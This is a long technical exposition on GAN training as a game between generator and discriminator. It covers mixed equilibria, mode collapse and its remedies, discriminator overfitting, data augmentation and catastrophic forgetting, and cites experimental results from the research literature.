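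Letting the players randomize, as in matching pennies, can also restore an equilibrium. In the Gaussian example, the mimic can draw a new center $u$ for each sample from a normal distribution with variance 3, then add noise with variance 1. The samples then have a total variance of 4 and match the target exactly. The detector can do no better than score everything ½, and the mimic gains nothing by changing. The game therefore has an equilibrium in mixed strategies even though it has none in single strategies, where every mimic is too narrow.

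In general, a mixed equilibrium could require infinitely many networks, but Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a finite mixture can come close. They assume that the payoff is bounded and smooth enough, and that a single generator can concentrate its output near any chosen sample. Against detectors with $p$ parameters, a mixture of $p/\varepsilon^2$ generators, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, gives an equilibrium in which the detector always answers ½ and neither player can gain more than about $\varepsilon$.

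The proof starts from an infinite mixture that reproduces the target and draws a finite number of generators from it at random. A detector with $p$ parameters can represent only a limited number of substantially different functions, and none of them can distinguish a large enough draw from the target. The number of generators needed depends on the detector's size rather than the target's complexity. The mimic can therefore win without fully copying the target, and Arora and colleagues develop this point into a bound on diversity.

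They also showed how to combine the mixture into a single network with one more layer and roughly $p^2$ parameters. The added parts pick one of the generators at random and shut off the others. This gives an approximate equilibrium without explicit randomization between networks, but the proof does not show that gradient training would find it. The frozen-detector results suggest that the GANs in those experiments had not found such an equilibrium, because their generators gained a great deal, and a generator can gain nothing against a detector that always answers ½.

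Arora and colleagues trained mixtures of five generators and five detectors. Training adjusted how often each network took part, and an extra term in the loss penalized dropping any of them. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of standard GANs reached an inception score of 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a single GAN and 7.34 for a single GAN five times as large. For a Wasserstein GAN, the score rose only from 3.82 to 4.04. Real images score 11.24. Mixing standard GANs raised the score more than adding parameters did, but mixtures of five are far too small for the theorem to apply.

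Double-oracle methods build a mixture gradually instead of fixing its size in advance. They keep a list of mimics and a list of detectors, and compute the equilibrium probabilities for a game restricted to those lists. Each player then trains a new network as its best response to the opponent's current mixture and adds it to its list. The process stops when neither player can find a response that improves its payoff. In matching pennies, two players who start with only heads add tails and then settle on playing each with equal probability.

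In a game with finitely many strategies, the double-oracle procedure must end at a mixed equilibrium, because each round adds a strategy that was not already on the list. Neural networks have a continuous range of strategies, and gradient training may miss the best response. A double-oracle GAN can therefore stop when an improvement exists but training has failed to find it.

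## Mimics that copy only part of the target

A mimic can produce flawless samples and still copy only part of its target. A generator of handwritten digits, for example, may draw convincing digits but never a 4. Researchers call the varieties within a target its modes and this failure mode collapse. Huang and colleagues explain that, strictly, mode collapse means producing much the same sample every time and mode dropping means leaving out some varieties, but they and many others use the terms interchangeably.

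*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) defines mode collapse without requiring anyone to decide what counts as a variety. A mimic shows $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-mode collapse if some set of outcomes has probability at least $\delta$ under the target but at most $\varepsilon$ under the mimic. If a tenth of genuine digits are 4s and the mimic never produces one, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.

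### From collapse to hopping

A GAN's detector normally scores samples one at a time, and the mimic's loss is an average over those scores. The loss doesn't compare imitations with each other, so against a fixed detector the mimic does best by always producing the highest-scoring sample, as in the coin example. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes each ordinary generator update as a partial collapse toward a single point.

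The detector responds to the crowding. Suppose the target has eight equally common varieties and the mimic produces only perfect copies of the first. The best-detector formula gives that variety a score of $\frac{1/8}{1/8+1}$, or 0.11, and every other variety a score of 1, because only the target produces them. Against this detector, a mimic that switched entirely to the second variety would average 1, while a perfect copy of the whole target would average 0.89, so the mimic gains more by crowding onto another variety than by spreading out. Once it has moved, the detector lowers the second variety's score and raises the first's, and the mimic moves again.

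This hopping is another form of cycling, and Metz and colleagues compare it to matching pennies. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues explain in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) why a collapsed mimic has trouble escaping. Identical imitations receive identical gradients, so training moves them all in the same direction and cannot separate them.

Metz and colleagues demonstrated hopping with eight narrow normal distributions evenly spaced on a circle of radius 2. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.02, so neighboring centers are more than 75 standard deviations apart. With ordinary training, the generator moved from cluster to cluster around the circle without settling, and it never gave significant probability to more than one at a time. A generator that drew handwritten digits column by column similarly passed through a series of single digit-like shapes.

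Plain GANs don't always hop between clusters, even on a ring. Lin and colleagues trained a different plain GAN on a similar ring of eight clusters, and it covered an average of 6.3 of them over ten runs.

### Why crowding can be a trap

In the ring experiment, the detector always lagged slightly behind the mimic. In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) asked whether a mimic could also get stuck against a detector that always responds perfectly. In their analysis, the target is $n$ distinct genuine samples, the mimic has $n$ imitations that it can move freely, and the detector can be any continuous function.

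They compared the usual separate judging with the paired loss that R3GAN later adopted. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, introduced paired comparison with the argument that a detector should use the fact that half of its samples are fake. If all of them look equally real, each should get a probability of ½, but an ordinary detector may score them all close to 1. The paired detector gives a genuine sample $x$ and an imitation $y$ unbounded scores $C(x)$ and $C(y)$, and the objective averages

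$$\log\frac{1}{1+e^{C(y)-C(x)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. The table gives the value of each game for two genuine samples and two imitations when the detector plays optimally. A lower value is better for the mimic.

| Position of the two imitations | Separate judging | Paired comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on a genuine sample | 0 | 0 |
| One on a genuine sample, the other elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 |
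| Both on the same genuine sample | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One on each genuine sample | −0.693 | −0.693 |

(The paired value in the second row assumes that the detector compares the matching imitation with the sample it matches.)

With separate judging, the mimic benefits from putting both imitations on the same genuine sample. There are then two fakes for every genuine sample at that point, so the detector's best score there is 1/3, which makes it less confident about the genuine sample. To reach perfect imitation, the mimic has to move one of the fakes away, but as soon as it does, the detector can identify that fake with certainty, and the value rises from −0.477 to −0.347. The collapsed position is therefore a strict local minimum, where any small move makes the mimic worse off.

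Paired comparison removes the benefit of crowding. The second imitation is paired with the genuine sample that the mimic has missed, and the detector can rank that sample above the imitation with arbitrarily high confidence. The second imitation therefore loses nothing by moving away from the first.

Sun and colleagues proved that separate judging of $n$ samples has $n^n - n!$ bad strict local minima, one for every way of placing all the imitations on genuine samples with at least two in the same place. Ten samples give almost ten billion. With paired comparison, every arrangement of the imitations has a path to perfect imitation along which the value never rises. The result on separate judging also covers the hinge and least-squares losses, but the theorem on paired comparison does not cover the Wasserstein loss.

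Gradient descent may still fail to follow such a path, because the path can be completely flat. In the two-sample case, the value stays at −0.347 until the moving imitation lands exactly on the missing sample, so no gradient guides it there. A real detector has limited flexibility and does provide gradients, but the theorem does not establish where they lead. It also assumes that the detector is always optimal. When both players learn by gradient steps, they can cycle without converging under either loss, which is why R3GAN needed gradient penalties as well as pairing.

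Sun and colleagues found the trap in a small experiment with 100 genuine points in two clusters, around 0 and 4. With separate judging, the imitations got stuck near 0, and the detector's loss stayed near 0.48, the size of the value in the table. The detector scored about 1/3 at 0 and 1 at 4, as the theory predicts for a collapsed mimic. With paired comparison, the mimic also collapsed at first, but it escaped after 800 iterations, about three times faster than the mimic with separate judging, which also eventually escaped.

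### Foresight, groups and pairs

The main remedies add different information to the game. Unrolling, the method of Metz and colleagues, gives the mimic foresight. Before each generator update, a computer works out how the detector would change over its next $K$ gradient steps and tests the mimic against that future detector. The real detector then takes only its normal step. If $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the two players' parameters and $\psi_K$ is the anticipated detector, the gradient of the objective $f$ is

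$$\frac{\partial f(\theta,\psi_K)}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial f(\theta,\psi_K)}{\partial\psi_K}\,\frac{d\psi_K}{d\theta}.$$

Simply training the detector for $K$ extra steps would give the mimic only the first term. The second term accounts for how the detector would change in response to a change in the mimic, which discourages crowding before it happens. With ten unrolling steps, the generator on the ring quickly spread over all eight clusters and converged.

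Metz and colleagues also tested the second term separately, using five mimic updates for each detector update so that the detector lagged behind. Training needed ten unrolling steps to converge without the term and five with it. The computation required for each update grows in proportion to the number of unrolling steps, $K$, and using too few steps can make the mimic worse. In a test with randomly colored digits, a mimic trained with one unrolling step reproduced the range of colors less accurately than a mimic trained with none.

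Other remedies let the detector assess samples in groups. Minibatch discrimination, which Salimans and colleagues introduced, gives the detector a measure of how close each sample is to the others in its batch. A collapsed mimic's samples are unusually close together, so the detector can use this measure to identify them. In an image-generation test, removing this feature reduced quality more than removing the class labels did. The simpler "packing" method of Lin and colleagues joins several samples from the same source, and the detector classifies the whole group at once.

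Lin and colleagues compared these methods on StackedMNIST, which has 1,000 varieties, using deliberately small detectors. Metz and colleagues had found that networks of reasonable size covered every variety without help. The unrolling results and the first baseline come from their own runs.

| Method | Varieties, detector ¼ of generator's size | Varieties, detector ½ of generator's size |
|---|---|---|
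| Plain GAN (Metz and colleagues) | 31 | 628 |
| Ten unrolling steps | 327 | 817 |
| Plain GAN (Lin and colleagues) | 79 | 488 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 264 | 837 |
| Packing, two samples | 485 | 841 |
| Packing, four samples | 667 | 820 |

All three methods helped, especially with the smaller detector, where packing did best. With the larger detector, their results were too close to rank.

Minibatch discrimination was less reliable in other tests. On Lin and colleagues' ring of eight clusters, it covered 4.3 while the plain GAN covered 6.3, but on a grid of 25 clusters it covered 23.8 and the plain GAN covered 17.3. In another StackedMNIST test, it covered 25 varieties and the plain GAN covered 79, while packing two samples covered all 1,000 in every run. A simpler group statistic, the standard deviation within a batch, raised coverage only from 857 to 881 in an earlier GAN that Huang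 and colleagues cite.

Pairing provides less information than a group, because each imitation comes with just one genuine sample. Even so, the generator in the R3GAN experiments produced all 1,000 varieties with pairing and only 693 without it. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Sun and colleagues found that pairing improved the Fréchet inception distance of a standard network from 49.1 to 33.8 (lower is better). When they also limited how far each layer of the detector could stretch its input, the gain was much smaller, from 28.1 to 27.2. In a network with a quarter of the usual channels, the gain was large again, from 45.2 to 31.3. They had predicted that narrow networks would benefit more, because extra width helps a network escape bad minima.

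Visual inspection is a poor test of any of these remedies. Metz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images looked about equally good with and without unrolling. But when they searched four generators for the closest match to each training image, the generator trained with ten unrolling steps had the best match for 61% of the images, and the one trained without unrolling had it for less than 1%.

### The local-equilibrium hypothesis

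Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, offer a rival explanation of mode collapse. They object to theories that assume an optimal detector, because nobody trains the detector to that point in practice, and they model the mimic and the detector as no-regret learners. Such learners may cycle, or they may approach a local equilibrium, where neither can gain much from a small change. Kodali and colleagues set cycling aside and hypothesize that mode collapse is a bad local equilibrium. A collapsed mimic would then have settled, unlike the mimic on Metz and colleagues' ring, which keeps moving.

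"On Convergence and Stability of GANs" reports that collapse often coincided with very steep detector slopes around some genuine samples. A sharp peak in the detector's score could draw many different imitations to the same place. The paper therefore proposes DRAGAN, which penalizes the detector when its slope near genuine samples differs from a chosen value, usually 1. Across 100 randomly chosen pairs of networks, the mean final inception score (higher is better) was 3.70 with DRAGAN, 3.49 with WGAN-GP and 2.91 with ordinary training. On a standard network that already trained well, DRAGAN scored 6.90 and ordinary training 6.99, so DRAGAN seems to help by preventing failures rather than by improving good runs.

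These results fit the hypothesis but don't confirm it. Collapse could cause the steep slopes rather than result from them, and a limit on steepness could also restrain a mimic that hops. Measuring the curvature of both players' losses in collapsed networks, as Berard and colleagues did for networks that produced good images, would test the hypothesis more directly.

The hypothesis is also compatible with Sun and colleagues' theorem. The best detector for their collapsed mimic gives the imitations a score of 1/3, but its scores just beside them can take any value. If those scores are lower, the imitations are on a small peak and cannot gain by moving slightly, even if the detector stays fixed. This position is both a trap in Sun and colleagues' sense and a local equilibrium with steep slopes around a genuine sample.

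### Collapse without an opponent

All these explanations involve two players, but a single network can also collapse. In *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026), Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues studied generators that work without a detector, moving samples from a starting distribution to the target along a learned velocity. In one set of experiments, training minimized the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $q$ is again the mimic and $p$ the target. This is an average over the mimic's samples, so a part of the target where the mimic produces no samples adds nothing to the loss directly.

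The starting distribution and the target had the same number of equally common clusters, and the velocity was a linear function of position. A rotation would have carried each starting cluster to its own target cluster. Depending on the random initial weights, some training runs converged to this rotation, while others sent two starting clusters to the same target cluster and left another uncovered. Brandon and colleagues showed that these collapsed solutions are stable, so further training does not correct them.

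They found no stable collapse with flow matching, which trains the velocity on paths that lead to genuine samples, so every variety contributes to the loss in proportion to how common it is. But the networks learned rare varieties later, so a mimic whose training ended early would lack them. In the linear theory, a variety's learning time is inversely proportional to its share of the target. In a small nonlinear network, reducing the smallest share from 16% to 4% increased that variety's learning time by a factor of about 2.7, rather than the 4 predicted by the linear theory.

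The exact results are for linear models, but they show that collapse does not require an opponent. They also suggest a cause that GANs may share, since a GAN generator's loss is also an average over its own samples. Hopping repeatedly among the same varieties, however, does require a detector that keeps changing. A single learner that follows the gradient of a fixed loss in small steps always reduces that loss, so it cannot return to a variety it has left.

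### Pooling encounters

A detector that judges single samples can miss how much of the target a mimic leaves out. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a target that produces every number between 0 and 1 with equal probability. One mimic produces only numbers between 0.2 and 1, also with equal probability. Another covers the whole range, but 70% of its numbers fall in the upper half. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the target, so no detector can exceed 60% accuracy on a single number from either.

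The two mimics are no longer equally hard to catch when the detector receives several numbers from the same source. The narrow mimic's numbers are always all above 0.2, while $m$ genuine numbers are all above 0.2 with probability $0.8^m$, so the best accuracy against this mimic is $1 - 0.8^m/2$. Against the lopsided mimic, the best detector counts how many numbers fall in the upper half.

| Numbers pooled | Best accuracy, narrow mimic | Best accuracy, lopsided mimic |
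|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 62% |
| 5 | 84% | 67% |
| 10 | 95% | 74% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% |

Lin and colleagues proved that no mimic with the same single-sample distance is easier to detect by pooling samples than this narrow one. More generally, mimics with severe mode collapse are almost as easy to detect by pooling as their single-sample distance allows, which is why packing discourages collapse during training.

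The contrast is even greater when the mimic hops between varieties. Suppose it copies each of eight equally common varieties perfectly but produces only one at a time, and the detector does not know which. Over a full cycle, a single sample from the mimic has the same chance of being any given variety as a genuine sample does, so the detector can only guess. But three genuine samples are all of the same variety only once in 64 times. A detector that rejects any source whose three samples match is therefore right 99% of the time, provided the mimic doesn't hop while the three samples are being taken.

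Smaller omissions take more samples to detect. If the mimic omits 1% of the target, the detector needs about 230 samples to reach 95% accuracy, and it has to know that they all come from the same source. A bank can examine a bundle of notes from one depositor, but a bird that meets wasps and hoverflies in no particular order has no such bundle.

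## How detectors fail: winning too early, memorizing and forgetting

A GAN's detector tells imitations from genuine samples, and its scores guide the mimic toward better imitations. A detector can become so good at telling them apart that its scores no longer guide the mimic. It can also classify samples poorly because it has memorized its training examples or forgotten imitations it used to catch.

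### When the detector wins outright

Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that the detector reaches its optimum before each update to the mimic. In practice, these updates tend to get worse as the detector approaches that optimum. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, traced the problem to the geometry of the distributions of real and generated data.

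A 128 × 128 pixel color image contains 49,152 numbers, but a generator may compute all of them from only 128 random inputs. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the outputs of such a network lie on thin sheets with no more dimensions than the network has inputs. Strong evidence suggests that real photographs also lie close to a thin sheet of their own. Two thin sheets in such a large space are very unlikely to coincide over any area, because an arbitrarily small random shift would separate them. They may cross, but the crossing has fewer dimensions than either sheet, so a sample lands on it with probability zero.

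A perfect detector therefore exists. It scores genuine samples 1 and imitations 0, except on a set of samples with probability zero, and its score is constant in a small region around almost every sample. As in the Dirac-GAN, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, $\log 2$, however close together the sheets are.

For example, suppose the target spreads its samples evenly along a line two units long, and the mimic does the same along a second line that crosses the first at its midpoint at an angle of one degree. The lines look almost identical, but they share only one point, so an unrestricted detector is always right. A real detector has limited resolution. If it cannot separate points less than 0.001 apart, it has to guess on the 5.7% of samples that fall within about 0.057 units of the crossing. It is still right about 97% of the time overall.

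The mimic learns from the slope of the detector's score, and a perfect detector's score is flat around almost every imitation. Real detectors are never quite perfect, and Arjovsky and Bottou calculated how much information the imperfection leaves. Suppose the detector's scores and slopes together differ from the perfect detector's by less than $\varepsilon$. With the original zero-sum loss, the gradient that reaches the mimic's parameters is then smaller than

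$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $M$ limits how strongly those parameters affect the imitations. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the gradient is at most about $0.01M$, and it shrinks further as the detector improves.

In one experiment, researchers trained a DCGAN, a standard image GAN of the time, for 1, 10 and 25 passes through its data. Each time, they then froze the generator and trained a new detector from scratch. The detector reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even though the images after 25 passes were very good. The generator's gradient under the original loss fell by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 detector updates.

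The non-saturating loss of 2014 keeps the mimic's gradient from vanishing when the detector rejects everything, but it doesn't make that gradient informative. For each imitation, the gradient contains the slope of the detector's score divided by the score itself. A perfect detector would make both zero, so with a nearly perfect one the gradient depends on the ratio of two small errors. Arjovsky and Bottou modeled these errors as independent random noise and showed that the updates would then have infinite variance, even when averaged over more samples. They acknowledge that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradients did become larger and noisier as the detector improved, except when the mimic had already converged. Steps along those gradients made the images noticeably worse.

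They also worked out what the non-saturating loss aims for when the two distributions do overlap. Against an optimal detector, its gradient is that of

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q).$$

The first term, the reverse KL divergence, penalizes missing varieties only slightly but heavily penalizes imitations that look unlike the target. The second term has the wrong sign and pushes the distributions apart. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest that this is why GANs tend to produce convincing images but drop modes.

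### A failure only for the engineer

A stalled mimic is a problem for someone who wants a good generator, but in an arms race it means the detector has won. If a bank rejects every forged note and never reveals which ones came close, the forger can't tell which changes helped. Likewise, if birds caught every hoverfly, one that looked slightly more like a wasp would survive no better than the others, so natural selection would not improve the resemblance.

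Such a complete victory is less likely in nature than in a GAN, because natural detectors are noisy. Birds differ from one another and often have only a brief view in poor light, so a slightly better imitation would fool some birds some of the time, which is enough for selection to act on.

Engineers can deliberately add instance noise to the samples, which damps the rotation of the Dirac-GAN and also spreads the two thin sheets into overlapping clouds. No detector can then separate them perfectly, and the gradient pulls each imitation toward nearby genuine samples. Arjovsky and Bottou warn that the mimic's updates must use noisy imitations too. Otherwise the mimic can exploit detector errors that occur exactly on its sheet. Training doesn't penalize these errors because noisy samples almost never land there.

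They also proved that matching the noisy distributions brings the clean ones closer together. If the noise has total variance $V$ and the noisy samples all fit inside a ball of diameter $C$, then the Wasserstein distance between target and mimic is at most

$$2\sqrt{V} + 2C\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where JS is the divergence between the noisy versions. Reducing the noise during training lowers the first term, but too little noise brings back the perfect detector.

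Keeping the detector weak causes a different problem, which is that training can collapse. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced BigGAN, then the largest GAN, in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. Its training always collapsed eventually, so they went back to versions saved 10,000 or 20,000 updates before a collapse and changed one setting at a time. Training collapsed immediately when they lowered the detector's learning rate or froze the detector. When the detector was frozen, its loss rose above 300 from its usual range of 0 to 3. Freezing the generator was harmless, and the detector's loss slowly fell toward zero.

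Brock and colleagues conclude that the detector must stay close to its best response. This is compatible with the perfect-detector theorem because BigGAN limits how far each of the detector's layers can stretch its input. With this limit, the detector's score cannot jump from 0 to 1 between two nearby sheets. It changes gradually, so the mimic still gets a direction in which to improve. The failure of the 8-billion-parameter video GAN trained without a gradient penalty suggests that these penalties have a similar effect.

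### Memorizing the genuine samples

A detector can also appear to win when it has only memorized its training set. BigGAN's detector had a loss close to zero for much of training, so Brock and colleagues tested it on genuine photographs it had not been trained on. It classified more than 98% of the training photographs as genuine, but only 50–55% of the new ones. The training set, ImageNet, has more than a million images, so a large dataset does not guarantee that a detector will generalize.

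The generator was nevertheless the best of its time, lowering the Fréchet inception distance (FID) on ImageNet from the previous best of 18.65 to 7.4. Brock and colleagues argue that a GAN's detector does not need to generalize, because its purpose is to extract a useful signal from the training data. This defense works for a detector that is discarded after training, but a bank would have to replace a detector that rejected half of all genuine notes.

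They also suspect that memorization makes training less stable. Once the detector has memorized the genuine images, they produce almost no gradient, so most updates come from the imitations. These updates push all scores toward "fake" until the detector suddenly misjudges many genuine images and its scores swing back. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain the spikes they observed in the detector's weights.

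A smaller detector has less room to memorize, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, makes memorizing harder, but both made BigGAN worse. The $R_1$ gradient penalty prevented collapse, but at its usual strength it lowered the inception score by 45%. The detector's accuracy on new photographs stayed at chance level with every such method tested. If a detector has memorized its genuine samples, its output can be flat at each of them and steep everywhere else. $R_1$ does not prevent this, although $R_2$ also restrains the steepness at the imitations.

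### Augmentation without leaks

Memorization is worse when data are scarce. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. Every run began similarly, but image quality eventually stopped improving and then declined, sooner for smaller subsets. At the same time, the detector's scores for genuine and generated images diverged, while its scores for held-out photographs moved toward its scores for generated images.

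They turned this last observation into a measure of overfitting:

$$r_v = \frac{\text{average training score} - \text{average held-out score}}{\text{average training score} - \text{average fake score}}.$$

The scores here are unbounded, and positive for samples the detector classifies as genuine. If they average 3 for training photographs, −1 for held-out ones and −2 for fakes, then $r_v$ is 4/5, or 0.8. A value of 0 means no overfitting, and 1 means that the detector gives held-out photographs the same average score as fakes.

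Holding out photographs is wasteful when there are few, so Karras and colleagues mostly used a simpler measure, $r_t$, the average sign of the scores for training photographs. Their target value was 0.6, at which the detector accepts 80% of the training photographs and rejects 20%.

The standard treatment for overfitting is augmentation, which alters training images at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colors. But adding rotated faces to a GAN's training set teaches the generator to produce rotated faces, a problem called "leaking". An earlier method, consistency regularization, trained the detector to give an image and its altered version the same score. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey and benchmark, explains that this method also leaks, because a detector that ignores rotation does not penalize the generator for producing rotated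 images.

Karras and colleagues avoided leaks by altering every image the detector receives, genuine or generated, including during the generator's updates. The detector almost never receives an unaltered image, so it can't easily memorize them. Even if each of 18 alterations were applied with a probability of only 0.1, only about 15% of images would be unaltered.

It is less obvious how the generator can learn what clean images look like under these conditions. Suppose the system turns an image to one of four random orientations with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it alone. All the genuine faces are upright, and a bad mimic draws every face upside down.

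| Probability $p$ of random rotation | Genuine faces still upright | Mimic's faces turned upright | Best detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

As long as the system sometimes skips the rotation, the two collections match only if the mimic draws upright faces. Augmentation therefore reduces the detector's advantage without moving the equilibrium. But at $p = 1$, when the system always applies the rotation, the collections match no matter how the mimic orients its faces.

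In general, an augmentation is safe if someone who knew the distribution of altered images could work out the original distribution, even if they couldn't restore any single image. Blacking out a random 90% of the images is safe by this criterion, because the remaining 10% still represent the original collection.

In practice, the margin has to be wider than the theory suggests, because networks trained on finite samples miss small differences. The generator always got the orientation right when $p$ was below about 0.85, and Karras and colleagues recommend keeping $p$ below 0.8 for augmentations in general.

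### Results on small datasets

The best augmentation strength depends on the amount of data. Strong augmentation worked best with 2,000 photographs and helped less with 10,000. With 140,000, every kind of augmentation made the images worse. Karras and colleagues therefore developed adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), which adjusts the strength during training. It starts $p$ at zero and, after every 256 images, raises it slightly if $r_t$ is above its target or lowers it slightly if $r_t$ is below. The researchers compared StyleGAN2 with and without ADA on several small collections.

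| Collection | Training images | FID without ADA | FID with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in museum art (MetFaces) | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 |
| Breast cancer tissue (BreCaHAD) | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 |
| Dogs | 4,739 | 19.37 | 7.40 |
| Cats | 5,153 | 5.13 | 3.55 |
| Wild animals | 4,738 | 3.48 | 3.05 |

The 1,944 tissue images are overlapping crops from only 162 originals. FID is biased when there are few genuine images, but a related measure without this bias also improved in every collection. On museum faces, this second measure fell from 35.66 to 2.41.

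Augmentation helps only up to a point. When Karras and colleagues trained on 2,000 face photographs, the system ended up applying augmentations almost all the time, well beyond the safe range, and quality began to decline once $p$ passed about 0.5. They also confirmed that using a smaller detector generally made the results worse and did not prevent overfitting.

Their measurements also show that without augmentation, the generator's gradients became very simple over time, because the overfitted detector based its scores on only a handful of features. The generator could then get all other features wrong without penalty.

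Small datasets are still difficult for newer GANs. In *Beyond Data Scarcity*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained R3GAN on about 3,600 images of developing human embryos. With settings similar to FFHQ's, the best FID was about 259. They attribute this to the detector memorizing the images in the first fifth of training, just as the usual schedule is reducing the gradient penalty from 150 to 15.

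They first lengthened the opening phase, during which the training settings change gradually, and the best distance fell to 70. They then reversed the penalty schedule, reasoning that memorization gets worse with time. A constant penalty gave a distance of 66.7, and one that rose from 15 to 150 gave 60.0. The final version combined a weaker rising penalty, from 5 to 40, with more augmentation and longer training, and reached 36.

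The improvement from 259 to 36 is too large to be an accident, but it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. The rising penalty alone had a modest effect, and Pan and colleagues saw some variation when they repeated two of the earlier configurations with different random seeds. Still, adding the generated images to an embryo classifier's training data raised the share of three-cell embryos it recognized from 6% to 69%. Genuine images of that stage are scarce because it is brief.

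### Forgetting old imitations

On the ring of eight clusters, a hopping mimic can return to a cluster the detector had driven it from. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) and *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) independently give the same explanation. Each detector update uses genuine samples and the mimic's latest imitations. As the mimic changes, the detector in effect learns a series of different tasks, with no examples from the earlier ones. Neural networks trained this way tend to lose old skills abruptly, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. GAN training makes the problem worse because the mimic shifts toward whatever imitations the current detector handles badly. Classifiers in Turing Learning can become overspecialized in a similar way.

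In the Dirac-GAN, for example, the detector needs a positive slope to catch a mimic to the right of the target and a negative slope to catch one to the left. The slope is its only parameter, so learning one value erases the other. A V-shaped score such as $|x|$ would catch the mimic on either side and guide it back to the target.

Thanh-Tung and Tran gave the detector a hidden layer so that its scores could form a V. They proved that the best detector against a single current imitation still has scores that only rise or only fall, so ordinary training does not produce the V. When they added one old imitation from the other side of the target, the detector learned a shape centered on the target, and the large oscillations shrank to small fluctuations.

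Forgetting also occurred in ordinary training. On the ring, the detector at update 3,500 accepted imitations from update 3,000 as genuine. In a GAN trained on handwritten digits, the detector gave each image in a fixed set of old fakes seemingly random scores at different times between updates 10,000 and 200,000. With a zero-centered gradient penalty, the old fakes consistently scored below ½.

Liang and colleagues isolated the effect in a different way. They saved a set of 70,000 fake digits at regular intervals while a GAN trained, then trained a new detector fully on each set in turn. Its accuracy on one set dropped sharply as soon as it had trained on the next, which shows that the skills needed at different stages conflict. As they acknowledge, GAN detectors don't normally train to completion at each stage, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary GAN training.

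This gives a second explanation for why gradient penalties stabilize training. Thanh-Tung and Tran found that with such penalties, the detector's "genuine" score peaks at each genuine sample and falls in every direction. The detector can use the same peak to distinguish the sample from imitations on any side, so it doesn't have to unlearn the peak when the mimic moves.

### Replay and other kinds of memory

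The direct remedy is to keep training the detector on old fakes. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, did this with a network that makes computer-rendered pictures of eyes look more realistic. They had noticed that the network could reintroduce visual flaws the detector had forgotten. The network's past images are still fakes, so they stored some in a buffer and drew half of the fakes in each batch from it. After each update, they replaced a random part of the buffer with new images.

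A buffer of this kind keeps images for a limited time. If it holds 10,000 images and each update replaces 50, an image stays for 200 updates on average. If the mimic then takes thousands of updates to return to an old trick, the buffer will contain hardly any examples of it. A larger buffer keeps images longer, but Thanh-Tung and Tran point out that the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension. Liang and colleagues add that replay halves the number of current fakes in each batch, so the detector learns less about the mimic as it is now.

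Replaying everything takes even more computation. *Continual Learning in Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) considers the related case of a generator that learns one collection of images after another. If it trains again on all the earlier collections whenever a new one arrives, the total work grows with the square of the number of collections. A hundred collections take 5,050 rounds of training instead of 100.

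Another approach stores information about the detector instead of its examples. Liang and colleagues adapted elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how important each parameter was for catching earlier fakes and adds a penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

to the detector's loss. Here $\theta_i$ is a parameter, $\theta_i^*$ its earlier value, $F_i$ its importance and $\lambda$ the strength of the memory. Important parameters become hard to change, while the others remain free to learn about new fakes. The method needs only two running totals per parameter, however long training lasts.

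On CIFAR-10, this memory lowered the FID of a DCGAN from 41.44 to 34.84. It helped less in two GANs that already restrained the detector's steepness, lowering FID from 30.23 to 29.67 for WGAN-GP and from 27.21 to 25.51 for a DCGAN with limited layers. This would be expected if such restraints already prevent some of the forgetting. On the ring of clusters, the memory slowed training by between 5% and 16%, depending on how often the system updated it.

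The earliest detectors in a training run are poor, and a network that protected everything it had learned from the start could never improve on them. Liang and colleagues therefore gradually weakened the protection of older memories.

### Training against past opponents

*An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2017) proposed Chekhov GAN, a method in which each player trains against its opponent's whole history.

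In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always responds to the opponent's latest move can be led from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Any fixed choice can be beaten, but a player who chooses among all three at random with equal probability breaks even on average. A player who responds to the opponent's entire record has a reason to keep using all three moves.

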